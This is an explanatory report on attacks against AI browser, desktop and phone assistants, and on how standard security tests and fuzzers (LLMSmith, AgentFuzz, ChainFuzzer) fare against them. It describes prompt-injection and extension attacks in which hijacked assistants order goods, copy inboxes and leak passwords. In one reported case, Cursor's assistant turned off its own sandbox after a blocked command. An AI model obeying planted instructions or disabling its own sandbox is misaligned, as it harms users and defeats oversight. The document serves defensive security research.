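Zenity got around OpenAI's safeguard by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and the order went through. Zenity didn't have to inject anything into Rufus, because Rufus received what looked like a customer's request from the customer's account.

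The bank in the earlier example has the same weakness. It could require extra confirmation for the transfer button on its dashboard, but its chat assistant also has a tool that starts transfers. A hijacked browser could avoid the confirmation by typing a request into the chat box. The bank would need to enforce the confirmation in the transfer service, which handles requests from both the button and the chat assistant.

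Zenity reported the attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February. Zenity says there was no patch because the attacks used Atlas as designed. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August for other product reasons, so the exact attacks can no longer be carried out. Zenity's demonstrations do not show how well the newer app would resist them.

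Zenity reported no success rate for either attack. It kept changing its pages until they worked, and a real attacker could do the same on their own accounts before targeting anyone else. The demonstrations therefore show that Atlas could be turned against its user, but not how often a single planted comment would have succeeded.

### Code that runs inside a logged-in page

Claude's browser extension was the only product in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test that could run its own code in a web page. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how Zenity exploited that ability with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent mail, Claude loaded the attacker's code and ran it in the user's session.

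That code copied the inbox to the attacker's server and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with an account the attacker controlled. Zenity also used access to the mailbox to take over Slack and X accounts. The attacker requested a sign-in code or password reset, and the hijacked assistant read the emailed verification code. This worked even for accounts that were not open in the browser.

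Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek reported that the attacks were still unpatched when Zenity published them in August. An attack is harder to contain when the assistant can run code, because one accepted instruction can start a program that takes many actions without calling the model again.

### Extensions that give the orders

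Forever Security, a company that studies attacks on users' devices, reached several browsers' built-in assistants without a prompt injection, using an attack it calls BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that these assistants have two parts. One is inside the browser and can look at the screen and act. The other runs on the vendor's servers and sends commands to the first through one trusted web page, such as Gemini's page for Chrome.

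A browser extension is not allowed to command the first part, but it may have permission to change web pages, as ad blockers do. Forever's extension used that permission and another for changing network traffic to put its own code into the trusted page. The browser then accepted the attacker's commands as if they came from the vendor. Training the model against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attacker had replaced the model's commands with their own.

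| Product | What the extension gained |
|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone, but no control of the agent |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots and browsing history |
| Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent |

BragJack requires the user to have already installed the attacker's extension, which is a much stricter requirement than reading a comment. An extension that can change every page could do plenty of harm without BragJack, but BragJack gave it powers that extensions normally lack, such as reading files from the computer. The published accounts conflict on whether the user also had to click once. Forever reported no real attacks.

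Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge's on 2 July. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated Chrome's flaw 8.8 out of 10, while Edge's received 4.2. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever's own account.

LayerX found a simpler flaw in Claude's browser extension, which accepted commands from any script running on a trusted website without checking who had put the script there. Any other extension could therefore insert a script to make Claude send an email, share a Drive file or copy private source code. Anthropic's update added internal checks but did not remove the channel through which scripts could send commands.

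A website could once do something similar. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes an attack on the same extension that used two ordinary flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the extension trusted every Claude subdomain, and one subdomain hosted a third-party component that could run an attacker's script. A malicious page could load that component in an invisible frame and send commands through it without the user clicking anything. Anthropic confirmed the problem within a day and patched the extension within three weeks. The component's maker fixed its flaw on 19 February 2026.

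### From the browser to the computer's files

Desktop systems mainly separate users from one another. A program on Windows, macOS or Linux normally runs with the rights of the person who started it, so it can open most of that person's files. Newer systems add some limits, such as asking the user before a program reads certain folders, but these are much looser than the barriers between apps on a phone. Browsers have traditionally compensated for this by restricting web pages' access to the disk.

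A user can open a local file in the browser by typing its address, and Comet's assistant could do the same. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows how a stranger could exploit that. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions far below the visible details. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant followed a link to the attacker's site, which led it to browse the computer's folders and open a file of passwords. It then sent the file's contents to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained them.

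In one run, Comet warned the user after the data had been stolen. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. Zenity (2026) calls this family of attacks on agentic browsers PleaseFix.

Perplexity treated the report as critical and stopped the assistant from opening local files, whatever its prompt contained. The first fix, in January 2026, blocked the usual form of a local address but missed a variant. Perplexity then blocked the variant too, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the attack no longer worked, almost four months after reporting it. Most users lose little from the fix because they can still open files by hand.

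Zenity's related attack on the password manager 1Password was much harder to fix. Perplexity had arranged for 1Password's extension to work with Comet, and in Zenity's tests the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed in to the 1Password website automatically. Zenity Labs reports that a similar invitation made Comet open the vault, reveal a password and send it to the attacker. In a second version, Comet also changed the account's password and collected the secret key that a new device needs to sign in.

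Two-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in with those details, but it would not have protected passwords that Comet read while the vault was open.

1Password said its product had no vulnerability, but added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require the user's approval before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity let users bar the assistant from chosen sites. Zenity says these measures could have stopped the attack, but users had to switch them on. Barring Comet from every password manager by default would have undone part of the integration Perplexity had advertised, a problem that did not arise with local files.

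### Browsers inside coding assistants

Several coding assistants include a small browser so that the model can preview the project it is working on. Forever Security examined five of them, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. A full browser stops pages from running commands on the computer, stops local files from reading other files, and keeps control of its own address bar. Each of the five failed to enforce one of these protections.

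| Product | What went wrong | Response and status at 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | A local page could read the whole disk | No reply to a report of 27 July; no fix |
| Microsoft's VS Code | A local page could read the whole disk | Report declined; no fix |
| Anthropic's Claude Desktop | A local page could read the whole disk | Forever's report declined; another company's accepted; not among those still open |
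| Cursor | A web page could get a command run | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Fixed on 13 October |

The file attack starts when a developer downloads a project and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project. One click opens that page, which searches the disk and sends what it finds to the attacker. On Forever's machine, it collected login keys, access tokens and configuration files. Codex did not restrict the page. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted it to its project folder, but the restriction did not cover a background script that the page could start.

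Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the developer had already chosen to trust the project folder. They have a point, since trusting a folder in VS Code already allows some code to run. Gal Weizman, who led the research, answers that the assistants are unusable without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". The trust prompt is also about a project, and a developer could reasonably agree to run its code without expecting a financial report to upload their login keys. Anthropic was also inconsistent, as it declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later.

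The attack on Cursor depended on the model's behavior and did not work every time. The page showed a harmless-looking button that hid a command for the assistant. The assistant asked to run the command, and the developer approved it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the assistant turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. An assistant should therefore not be able to turn off its own sandbox.

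Copilot's flaw was less serious than the others. It let a page show GitHub's address above a fake sign-in form, which could help an attacker steal a password, but it did not give the page access to the computer.

Desktop assistants can also have command injection flaws, an older kind of vulnerability. Koi's *PromptJacking* reports them in three extensions that Anthropic wrote to connect Claude Desktop to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. If a user asked an innocent question and Claude read a malicious website while answering, the website could run code on the user's computer. Snyk found the same kind of flaw in a tool server.

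### A route from a website to the desktop

Claude's Dispatch feature let people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the computer. Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on Claude's website, although the site had no link to the feature. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), an attack requires the victim to have Dispatch turned on, Claude Desktop open, and a browser extension that can run scripts on Claude's site. The extension might be malicious from the start, or a legitimate one with a flaw or a compromised update.

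In Forever's test, a script on the page sent Claude four messages in the user's name, asking it to install a software package. Claude first questioned the unfamiliar package but agreed after a further message. Claude also asks for approval before it acts, but the approval buttons appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, and the script clicked any "Allow" button every second. The package's installer then opened the Calculator program. It could instead have copied files or given the attacker a way to regain access later.

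The approval step failed because the attacker controlled the interface where the user was supposed to give approval. A button in an operating system dialogue would have been harder for the extension to press. The model's caution about the package also did little to help, because the attacker could reply as the user.

Forever reported this on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later, but closed it because Anthropic had already found the problem itself. In October it told the researchers that it aimed to retire Dispatch at the end of that month. In early November the researchers said that the attack still worked, and Dispatch's help page said that existing users on some plans could keep using the feature. Forever believes that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but its write-up includes no test of them. Forever demonstrated the attack on only one computer,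 but if Dispatch works as described, an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account.

### How phones keep apps apart

Android and iOS isolate apps much more strictly. Each app has its own storage, which other apps normally cannot open, and needs the user's permission to access things like contacts or the camera. A malicious game therefore cannot read the bank app's files, even though the same person installed both. Phone assistants bypass this isolation in three main ways.

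Some assistants work through the user's accounts instead of apps. Google's Gemini can read a user's calendar on Google's servers without touching the calendar app's files on the phone. *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 study by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, put instructions in calendar invitations, which Gemini read when the user asked about their schedule. The hijacked assistant could then operate lights, window shutters and a boiler in a connected home, and on an Android phone it could open Zoom and start a video call. Some of these actions ran only after the user typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks", so they did not appear to follow from the invitation. The researchers told Google before publishing, and Google added further confirmations and checks for injections.

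The study is good evidence of what a hijacked assistant can reach, because Gemini was a finished product and the actions were physical. Google has since changed both the model and its protections, so we can infer little from the study about how often the same invitations would work now.

Other assistants read the screen. Android has an accessibility service, which people who cannot see or touch the screen depend on, that lets a program read the text in other apps and press their buttons. An assistant with permission to use this service can operate a banking app much as the phone's owner can. Apple gives outside developers no equivalent on the iPhone. iPhone apps offer particular actions to the system's assistant, so an assistant can generally do only what each app's developer has made available.

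When an assistant reads the screen, everything displayed becomes part of its prompt. Suppose a customer asks a phone assistant to pay a restaurant bill through the bank's app, and a text message arrives during the payment. The first line of the message appears in a notification at the top of the screen. Anyone who knows the customer's phone number can therefore add text to the prompt. A malicious app can also cover the real account number with a false one, if it has permission to draw over other apps.

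An assistant may take a screenshot, send it to a model on a server and receive instructions to press a certain point on the screen. If another app changes the display in the meantime, the assistant presses whatever is now at that point. People rarely have this problem because they usually notice a new window before pressing.

These weaknesses follow from how Android and screen-reading assistants work, so they show what an attacker could try, but not how often an attack would succeed. The bank can limit such attacks, because since Android 14 an app can mark sensitive parts of its screen so that only genuine accessibility tools can read or press them. This would also block an assistant that the customer wanted to use for payments.

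A third kind of assistant comes with the phone. AI Central's *Open Sesame*, a newsletter article, reports that Samsung ships Comet on the Galaxy S26 with "OS-level access". That phrase is too vague to show which apps Comet can read or control. If Comet can act in other apps without the usual permission, even users who never chose to install an agent would have to consider what a hijacked one could do.

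### Reach, user action and repair

| | Browser | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal isolation | Between sites | Mainly between users | Between apps |
| What the assistant can cross into | Every site where the user is logged in | The user's files and programs | Linked accounts; on Android, other apps' screens |
| Harm demonstrated | Messages sent, goods ordered, mailbox copied | Files stolen, programs run | Home devices operated, video call started |
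| What the user did | Asked about a post or an email, or had installed an extension | Accepted a meeting, opened a downloaded project, or had installed an extension | Asked about the calendar |
| Easiest repair | Check who is sending commands | Block local files; confine commands | Confirm actions; restrict screen access |

A desktop assistant can do the most damage to one machine, because a program with the user's rights can also read what the browser has stored, including some logins. A browser assistant can do more damage to other people. Zenity's phishing messages came from a real friend's account, and each recipient with the same browser might have been the next victim. Phones separate apps most strictly by default, so the danger there depends heavily on the assistant's permissions.

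The action an attack requires from the user is often one the product's advertising encourages, such as asking for a summary or accepting a meeting. Advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped the Atlas or Comet users, who never chose to visit the attacker's site. It would help more against the extension attacks, where the user has to install an extension first, though a legitimate extension can become malicious through an update.

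Flaws were fixed fastest when they came from a missing check in ordinary code. Anthropic fixed the ShadowPrompt flaw in its extension within three weeks, and Cursor fixed its own flaw in three weeks. Blocking Comet's access to local files took longer but worked. Nobody has found a comparable fix for an assistant that must read strangers' text and act in the user's accounts, because removing either ability would defeat the product's purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that patches leave the assistant's authority unchanged, so companies should decide how much of it they can remove.

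Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to assistants. An assistant working on one site could then not access another site's data unless something outside the model allowed it. This would have stopped a comment on X from reaching WhatsApp. It would also hinder a user who wanted the assistant to copy flight times from an email into a calendar, so the browser would need a reliable way to tell when the user had asked for data to move between sites.

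Roesner and Kohlbrenner went further in their paper, recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now, although the accompanying web page advises only caution. The stronger advice seems right for a browser that is logged in to a bank. A separate browser profile with no saved logins would give the assistant much less to misuse, and the user could still read public pages in it.

The bank cannot choose its customers' browsers, so even if its own dashboard contains no AI, a hijacked assistant could submit transfers through customers' genuine sessions. If the bank asked for approval in the same browser, the assistant could give that approval itself. Approval on the customer's phone is safer, provided that the phone shows the payee and the amount and that the same assistant cannot also operate the phone.

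## Which flaws do standard security tests find, and which do they miss?

A bank would normally test its app, chat assistant and dashboard with several standard methods before release. These methods are all older than LLMs, and each still finds real flaws in an application that contains one, but they rely on conditions that a learned model can break.

| Method | What it examines | What it relies on | A flaw it could find at the bank | A flaw it would probably miss |
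|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | The source code, without running it | The code shows where data can go | A database command built from the model's text | A transfer that a stranger's message triggers |
| Dynamic scanning | The running application, from outside | A flaw produces a recognisable response | A search page that runs a visitor's script | A planted instruction that takes effect when another user asks a question |
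| Fuzzing | The running program, with many varied inputs | Small changes reach new code, and failures are obvious | A malformed photograph that crashes the image decoder | A false summary of a message |
| Dependency scanning | The outside components and their versions | The version determines the behaviour | An old library with a published flaw | A provider's change to its model |
| Manual penetration testing | Whatever skilled testers choose to attack | The findings remain true after the test | Another customer's balance, obtained by asking | A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations |

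### Static analysis: following data through a model

Static analysers find injection flaws by taint analysis. They mark data from outside the program as tainted and follow it through the code. They report a flaw if the data reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without passing through a sanitiser, which is code that makes it safe. If the program joins tainted text to a fixed string, the result is also tainted. The analyser removes the mark if the program converts the text to a whole number, because a whole number can't contain a command.

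The analyser needs a rule like this for every function, and no rule works well for an LLM. Suppose a prompt consists of pieces *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> and the model answers *y*. A cautious rule marks the answer if any piece of the prompt is tainted:

tainted(*y*) = tainted(*x*<sub>1</sub>) or tainted(*x*<sub>2</sub>) or … or tainted(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The bank's assistant reads messages from strangers, so this rule marks nearly all of the assistant's output as untrusted, including the correct details of a transfer the customer asked for. The opposite rule treats every answer as trusted, so it misses the path from a stranger's message to the transfer tool. The correct label depends on whether the message changed the model's decision on a particular occasion, which nobody can determine from the source code.

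The cautious rule is still useful at sinks where model output should rarely arrive unchecked. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in LLMSmith, a tool that looks for remote code execution (RCE), where an attacker runs their own code on someone else's server. LLMSmith searches the source code of frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build applications with LLMs, for chains of function calls that start at a function meant for developers and end at one that executes code. In one LangChain example, the developer creates an assistant that answers questions about a table, and the framework runs whatever Python code the model writes to work out the answer.

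LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, and 13.7% were false alarms. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed RCE, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The paper reports that 13 received CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued flaws, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report 11.

The researchers then tried to attack 51 applications that might have inherited these flaws, and succeeded with 17. A dangerous function in a framework therefore doesn't always make an application that uses it exploitable. Prompt filters, isolated processes and the model's own unpredictability can all hinder an attack.

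In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, applied the cautious rule to 4,772 projects on GitHub. Their tool marks the output of 97 known LLM functions as tainted and follows it to 236 kinds of sink. They measured how the results changed as they added further steps:

| Analysis | Reports | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking alone | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| Also recognises developers' own functions for calling a model | 263 | 95 | 168 |
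| Also has an LLM review each path | 132 | 85 | 47 |
| Also checks whether an outsider can influence the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 |

The last two steps removed most of the false alarms, but they also seem to have removed 17 real flaws, though the paper counts only four misses. Developers had confirmed just seven vulnerabilities by publication, so the "real" column depends mostly on the researchers' judgement.

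### Dynamic scanning: deciding what counts as a failure

A dynamic scanner sends known attack strings to a running application and examines the responses. It might put a harmless script into a search box, then check whether the page returns it in a form the browser would run. Adding an AI assistant to a bank's website doesn't make this test less effective on the site's ordinary pages.

A scanner that sends a script as a test string works less well through a chat box, because the model may refuse the string, reword it or explain it. An explanation can contain the script as plain text, which a crude scanner would wrongly report as a flaw. The same scanner would probably miss the flaw in DeepSeek's website, where the script appeared only after the model had decoded a string.

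Testers call the rule that separates a pass from a failure an oracle. A crash is an easy oracle, but a hijacked assistant may produce a polite answer and a perfectly valid tool request. The bank's testers would have to write a separate oracle for each kind of harm:

| Harm | Possible oracle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model output runs as code | Send a harmless marker and watch for it at functions that execute code | Functions that the testers did not list |
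| Another customer's data leaks | Create a fake customer with a unique phrase in their records and search the answers for it | A translation or paraphrase of the phrase |
| The assistant makes an unrequested transfer | Play a customer who never asks for one, then check the transfer log | An attacker who changes the payee on a transfer the customer did ask for |
| A summary is false | Compare it with facts that a person has listed in advance | Errors about anything not on the list |

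The transfer test works because the testers wrote the customer's side of the conversation, so they know what the customer wanted. A scanner monitoring real conversations would have to infer that from the customer's words, as the model does. As with TicketOracle, the log is more useful to check than the assistant's reply.

### Fuzzing: searching the space of sentences

A conventional fuzzer starts with valid inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. It keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program and repeats this very quickly. This is still a good way to test the code that decodes photographs or loads model files, where a single wrong byte can expose a memory error.

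Random changes are much less useful for prompts. Changing one letter of "transfer" usually produces a misspelling that the model still interprets as "transfer". There are also too many possible prompts to search at random, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>200</sup>, sequences of 50 words. Each attempt needs a call to the model, which takes time and may cost money. *AgentVigil* (2025) points out that a tester outside the application learns only whether an attack succeeded, not how close a failed attempt came.

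Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, used the application's source code to provide that missing guidance. (They are a different group from the one that built LLMSmith.) Their tool, AgentFuzz, tests agents, another name for assistants:

1. It finds each sink in the agent's code and traces the functions that lead to it. Their names usually describe what they do, so an LLM can use them to write a request that should make the agent call the right tool.
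2. It sends the request and records which functions the agent calls.
3. It scores each request and chooses the best one to improve. An LLM may reword it to reach the right tool. If the right tool ran but a condition in its code blocked the way, AgentFuzz calculates text that satisfies the condition.
4. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless marker and checks that it arrives there.

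AgentFuzz's third step helped with an agent whose search tool ran part of the search text as Python, but only if the text contained a particular phrase. Randomly generated text would be very unlikely to contain that phrase, but AgentFuzz could find it in the code.

The score of a request is

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*

where *S* is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. The distance to the sink is *x*, and *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or route. A request rated 8 that stops two steps from the sink scores 4.25 before the penalty. Of that, 4 points come from the rating and only 0.25 from the distance, so the meaning of a request counts for far more than how close it gets.

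In a test on 20 popular open-source agents, AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of them, with no false alarms. It took about two hours on average to find each one. On the same agents, LLMSmith found only 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms, a far worse result than in its developers' own test. It missed 16 flaws because its list of dangerous functions was too short, which would be easy to fix. Another nine misses were harder to fix because the agents chose which function to call while running, and LLMSmith couldn't follow the connection in the code.

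AgentFuzz's stated recall (the share of flaws it found) of 97% is probably too high, because it comes from a list of 35 flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. The researchers also checked 83 of the 794 sinks where it had found nothing, and one was vulnerable. The agent containing that sink stored the attacker's text and used it in a later exchange. One miss in 83 would suggest about ten among all 794, though one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

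He and colleagues later compared all three tools on 35 known flaws, and AgentFuzz came last. Separating the results by what each tool could analyse gives a fairer picture:

| Known flaws | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| The 22 that allow code injection | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| The 12 that AgentFuzz could test | 10 | 2 | 7 |

AgentFuzz needs a complete, runnable application, but many of these flaws were in frameworks. TaintP2X found only one more code injection flaw than LLMSmith, and most of its lead came from types of flaw that LLMSmith does not check for. Also, 17 of the flaws came from the LLMSmith and AgentFuzz papers, so the set was not independent of the tools. It makes sense to use static analysis to search large amounts of code, then fuzzing to confirm the suspected flaws.

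A flaw may also depend on several tools used in sequence. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the sequence runs code from an unknown source.

ChainFuzzer starts from dangerous sinks and works backwards through the tools that could supply their data, including through shared files and databases. It then rewrites a request until the agent follows the whole chain, which raised the share of chains it could reach from 27% to 95%. It found 365 flaws in 20 agents. Testing each tool separately would miss 302 of these flaws because they require more than one tool. ChainFuzzer had the source code and deliberately steered the agents, so its results show that these chains exist but don't measure how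 often a malicious web page would lead an agent through one.

### Dependency scanning: libraries, hosted models and model files

A dependency scanner lists an application's outside libraries and looks up their versions in databases of known flaws. Running one takes little effort and is still worthwhile. Of the 35 flaws in the 2026 comparison, 14 were in LangChain or its experimental companion library, and all 14 have CVE numbers, so a scanner with a current database should be able to flag an application that uses an affected version.

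A model on a provider's server doesn't appear in that list. If the bank's code asks for a model by a general name, the provider may switch that name to a new version, and the assistant's behaviour can change overnight even though the bank's code hasn't. A bank that runs its tests only when its own code changes won't notice. The change could be large, judging by how much the models in the TicketOracle experiment varied. The bank can request a fixed version if the provider offers one, and can also run its tests on a schedule.

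Developers who download a model face a different danger, because some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions create ordinary data such as numbers and lists, but others fetch a Python function by name and call it, because some objects need a function to rebuild them. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run during loading, so testing the model's answers afterwards cannot prevent the attack.

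A phone app that contains only a LiteRT model does not load pickle files, but its developer may have downloaded a pickle model and converted it to LiteRT. In that case, the risk is to the developer's machine, which may hold the app's source code and signing keys.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the popular repositories they examined on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Scanners check these files against lists of dangerous functions. The researchers got two malicious models past two leading scanners. One model used functions missing from the lists, and the other called a forbidden function indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless language model with over a million downloads.

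By contrast, the loader in PyTorch, the most popular framework for developing models, allows only a short list of safe functions by default. This is stricter, but it rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Because of this, some libraries turn the restriction off, so their users must rely on scanners again.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, and rejecting that many harmless models will tempt some developers to turn it off. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a study of how attackers evade model scanners, left PickleBall out of its tests on the grounds that someone must specify the permitted functions by hand. Kellas and colleagues say that the tool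 does this automatically.

A safer choice is a format that can't contain instructions. SafeTensors stores only the weights, and the application supplies the model's structure from its own code. This prevents the file from running code, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

Formats that also describe a model's structure are more convenient but harder to secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that let model files run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular framework. Keras describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain data format, but the loader must turn that description into working objects, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in that process. The paper's survey of people who work with models found that security-oriented names and documentation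 made users more confident than these results justify.

### Manual penetration testing

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, usually for a fixed period. They can combine several small flaws and recognise when an action is valid but wrong. People experimenting by hand found many of the attacks on finished products described in earlier sections. A scanner would have had no basis for connecting a comment on X with a delivery address on Amazon.

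However, testers can try very few of the possible conversations in a week. If they fail to hijack the bank's assistant, a more patient attacker may still succeed. The provider may also change the model the following month, so the test results may no longer apply. Even a successful attack may not work when the bank's engineers try to reproduce it.

The testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team, advises developers to plan for that possibility and be very careful about which tools they give an agent. At the bank, testers could replace the model with a short script that calls the tools directly, first requesting a neighbour's account and then a transfer to an unknown payee. These ordinary tests should give the same result every time. A sound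 permission check would refuse the first request, but the transfer would go through. The bank would then know the worst a hijacked assistant could do, but not how often a stranger's message would make the real model do it.

### Would ordinary tests catch the serious failures?

If attacks usually pass through the model to reach an existing flaw, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue, then careful ordinary testing should catch most serious failures. AgentFuzz's results partly support this. All 34 vulnerabilities it found were of familiar kinds, such as code injection and SQL injection. Some developers had relied on the model to protect functions that they should have protected in code. For example, the prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent included an instruction to reject any request with potential security risks. A reviewer could have spotted this weak protection without running the model.

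Ordinary tests can miss familiar flaws when input passes through a model first. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws when its seeds were requests written for each agent, but only 19 when they were standard attack strings and stock prompts. Most of the flaws ChainFuzzer found also involved a familiar kind of sink, an operation that is unsafe to run on untrusted input, but the agent reached it only after using several tools.

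These studies searched only for old flaws, so they also can't show that most failures are old flaws. The bank's transfer tool would not be on their lists of dangerous functions, so an unwanted transfer would not appear in their totals. Singh and colleagues matched nine of OWASP's ten LLM risks to known software weaknesses, but naming a weakness does not give a scanner a way to recognise it.

When a stranger's message causes a transfer, tests of each component would still pass, because no single component is responsible for the requirement that only the customer may decide to make a payment.

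How well standard tests work therefore depends on what the application lets the model do. For an agent that writes and runs code, adapted versions of these tests probably find many of the worst flaws, so developers should start with those tests. The bank's assistant has a few fixed tools behind permission checks, so once those checks work, its most serious remaining failure is the unwanted transfer. The bank would learn almost nothing about that risk from clean results from a code analyser, web scanner, conventional fuzzer and dependency scanner.

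## How can an application be tested when an attack works only sometimes?

If the bank's testers plant an instruction in a test customer's messages and find no unwanted transfer in the log, the attack has failed once but may still succeed on the next attempt. The bank therefore needs to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal.

### What a run of failures proves

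Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one result does not change the chance of the next. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 26%, ten attempts all fail about 5% of the time. A tester who sees ten failures can therefore rule out rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out 20%. For larger samples the limit is close to 3/*n*:

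| Failures without a success | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An attacker needs only one success. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a stranger sent it to 10,000 of the bank's customers and each of them asked the assistant about it, the stranger could expect about 100 transfers.

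### Attempts that affect one another

The formula does not hold for trials that share a conversation, as TicketOracle's did, because each answer can influence the next. Starting a new conversation each time removes that problem, but a tester still learns less from repeating one prompt than from varying the wording. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that an attacker making ten attempts would fool one small model at least once 99.6% of the time by varying the prompt, and 93.6% of the time by repeating it. Repetition works less well because a wording that has failed is more likely than average to fail again. These estimates are rough, since the measured rates behind them came from 24 samples in each condition and had margins of about 20 percentage points either way.

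Differences between scenarios have a larger effect. When the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong injections, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 10% of attempts succeeded in half the scenarios and none succeeded in the other half, the average for one attempt would be 5%, but even 100 attempts would break only half the scenarios. A tester who wants to know how often a persistent attacker would succeed therefore has to measure it with repeated attempts, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt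 rate alone.

The success rate also depends on which attempts the tester counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted.

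Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the competition and about a ninth of the model's single-attempt rate in the other test. The participants ranged from beginners to experts, and in most scenarios an attack also had to leave no trace in the assistant's reply. However, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers often would not have.

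### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers often measure resistance with a fixed set of attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024), one of the most widely used sets, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat workspaces. A case might pair a request to summarise unread email with an attacker's goal of sending out the user's calendar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo puts the attack text where an outsider's words would appear, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks whether money was moved or an email was sent.

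An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the runs are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, an LLM judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, while fixed checks counted 15.4%.

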